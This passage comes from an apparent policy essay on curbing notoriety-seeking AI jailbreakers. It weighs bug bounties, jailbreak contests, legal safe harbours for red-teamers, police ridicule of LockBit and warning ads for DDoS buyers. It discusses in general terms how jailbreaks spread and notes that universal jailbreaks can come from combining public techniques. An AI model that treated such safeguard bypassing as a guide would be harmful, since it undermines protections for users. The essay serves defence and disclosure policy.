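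Three of the four jailbreakers still post publicly, so a count of public jailbreaks would hardly change. But the one who takes the bounty has a dangerous jailbreak, the kind a company most wants to keep private. A bounty could therefore be worth its cost even if it does almost nothing to reduce notoriety-seeking in general. It would not sway anyone who values public credit at more than $14,000, as a celebrity jailbreaker might.

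Nobody seems to have measured whether bounties have this effect. The available facts mostly concern how little people use or trust the schemes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded a total of six reports, and that the recent average reward was $250, the scheme's minimum. (The post dates the scheme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it.) The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders can't rule out that it was stingy or that few people had heard of the scheme.

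One stated aim of Anthropic's programme is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. That is useful, but someone other than the poster can file the report, so the programme may reward that person without changing the poster's habits. People with a record in security or biology find it easiest to get into private programmes, but most of them would probably have reported a dangerous jailbreak anyway, because their careers depend on being trusted.

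Companies could test whether their programmes draw people away from publishing jailbreaks by comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. If those who got in posted far fewer jailbreaks publicly over the next year, the programme would be having that effect. The test would miss jailbreaks posted under a second name, and no company has announced such a study.

### Do prizes create more attackers?

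Prizes also advertise jailbreaking. In late 2022 one jailbreaker thought the scene's core was about a dozen people on Twitter, and a contest has since attracted 30,000 people. Many of them would presumably have found the hobby without the contest, since chatbots became popular in the same period. But an organiser who publishes tutorials, rankings and hundreds of thousands of example prompts is training newcomers, and nothing obliges those newcomers to keep to permitted targets after the contest.

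Contests can teach people to jailbreak models, but how much this matters depends on how scarce the skill is, and it doesn't seem very scarce. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite tests that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A contest on a poorly defended model therefore teaches people what a patient reader could learn anyway, while a contest on a well-defended model may produce a few more experts, whose methods the company sees first.

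Bounty money has attracted people with little skill. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reported that technology companies were receiving a flood of badly researched, AI-written reports, which made real flaws harder to spot. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that the code-sharing site responded to the same problem by splitting its bounty into public and private schemes.

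The flood of worthless reports makes it harder to redirect recognition. A company that has to read thousands of them takes longer to answer the good ones, and every extra week of waiting makes a public post more tempting. A private scheme solves this for people the company already knows, but newcomers who want to make a name for themselves still face the delay.

Paying testers can also compromise them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) thought payment from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the independence of outside testing. Anyone whose income depends on a bounty has a reason not to embarrass the company that pays it, which may be part of why bounties appeal to companies.

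### Protection for people who test without being asked

Some researchers keep quiet about weaknesses because they fear retaliation from the company. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced existing images, and because it gave no refunds, the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars. Researchers could also be sued. OpenAI had argued in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

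Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, testers would report weaknesses promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, so that access wouldn't depend on knowing someone at the company.

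More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the case to Congress in June 2024 with *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encouraged bounties and protections for security research but not for AI safety research. Longpre and others followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which asked for standard report forms and a way to send a report to every company affected, since one jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

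Companies have adopted some of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the paper's authors found the new scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that opts in gets a badge on its programme page, treats good-faith attempts to bypass a model's safeguards as authorised, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards or decide alone what counts as good faith. It doesn't have to pay for jailbreaks or expand the list of systems people may test. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's ordinary bounty policy still left good faith to the company's "sole determination".

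Safe harbours could help with some people who want fame, though they are not aimed at them. HackerOne's definition of good faith requires access "solely" for testing or fixing a flaw, so it doesn't protect somebody who posts a jailbreak for laughs an hour after a launch. Somebody who wants credit and is willing to wait can publish under their own name after 90 days without fear of a lawsuit, but by then the company may have replaced the model, and the press will have lost interest in it.

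Without protection, suspensions harm researchers more than hobbyists. A hobbyist who loses an account loses little and may gain a story about censorship, while a researcher who needs it for several projects loses much more. Longpre and colleagues found that some researchers responded to the uncertainty by sharing findings only with close contacts. This deprives the public of the warning and leaves more of the attention to people seeking notoriety.

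### Mocking LockBit

Police have also tried to damage attackers' reputations. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, with the FBI and other forces, seized the website on which the ransomware group LockBit published stolen data. Officers kept the site's design and used the gang's countdown clocks to release news about arrests and help for victims. They promised to reveal the identity of the leader, known as LockBitSupp, when one clock ran out. When it did, they posted only that they knew who he was and where he lived, that he drove a Mercedes and not the Lamborghini he had claimed, and that he had "engaged with law enforcement". In May they named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him.

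LockBit, which had once paid people to get its logo tattooed, was a good target for ridicule. But its name was also a business asset. It rented its software to other criminals, who had to trust that their boss could protect them and wasn't talking to the police. Victims had to believe that it would delete their data if they paid, and the police announced that it hadn't always done so.

The group's standing fell sharply. The security company Trend Micro, which had helped with the operation, found that more than two thirds of the victims LockBit listed in the following weeks were old ones it had reposted. The agency said the group's monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73% by May. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of the year.

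It is hard to say how much of this was due to mockery. Police had also taken the group's servers and released decryption keys, and after the sanctions a victim who paid risked breaking the law. Two leading Russian-language crime forums had banned LockBitSupp over a dispute about money weeks before the operation, so his reputation was already suffering. The damage was also not permanent, since LockBit released a fifth version of its software in September 2025.

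Ridicule would work differently on jailbreakers, most of whom have no customers to lose. Their peers care about skill, so proof that a claimed jailbreak doesn't work should hurt more than an insult. KELA's check of the supposed OpenAI logins and Forescout's decoy water plant might have hurt attackers in this way. A company that jeered at a teenager for a real jailbreak would look like a bully and give the teenager a better story to tell. Anonymity also limits ridicule, because someone whose pseudonym has been embarrassed can pick another, though they would lose any reputation the old one had earned.

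### Advertisements and arrests

The evidence for warnings is better. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge studied police action against booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling young men in Britain who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. During those six months, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising.

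This evidence comes from one campaign in one country, and the figures record where the victims were, not the attackers. But the comparison with the United States suggests that a general decline in the market is an unlikely explanation, and advertisements are cheap.

Collier and colleagues also compared other kinds of police action, using five years of attack data. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. After the forum HackForums closed its booter section in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018, they fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Making attacks harder to buy seems to have reduced them more than publicizing court cases did.

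Probably few of the people who saw the advertisements were seeking notoriety. Many buyers of such attacks want to knock a rival out of an online game, and customers who pay someone else to carry out an attack have little to boast about. The closest evidence on people who do like credit is Maimon and colleagues' finding that gossip about the police deterred website defacers only when it reached them privately. The British advertisements were also private, since people saw them alone, at a moment of curiosity.

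Arrests stop the people arrested. Anonymous Sudan stopped both attacking and advertising once the two brothers were in custody. Most jailbreakers, though, have not clearly committed a crime, and users would soon mock a false threat of prosecution. A chatbot could still show a private, accurate message to users who repeatedly try to get past a refusal, telling them that the company may suspend their account and where to report a jailbreak for credit. Companies already see these attempts as they happen, so they could show the message to half of these users and compare how many in each half stop.
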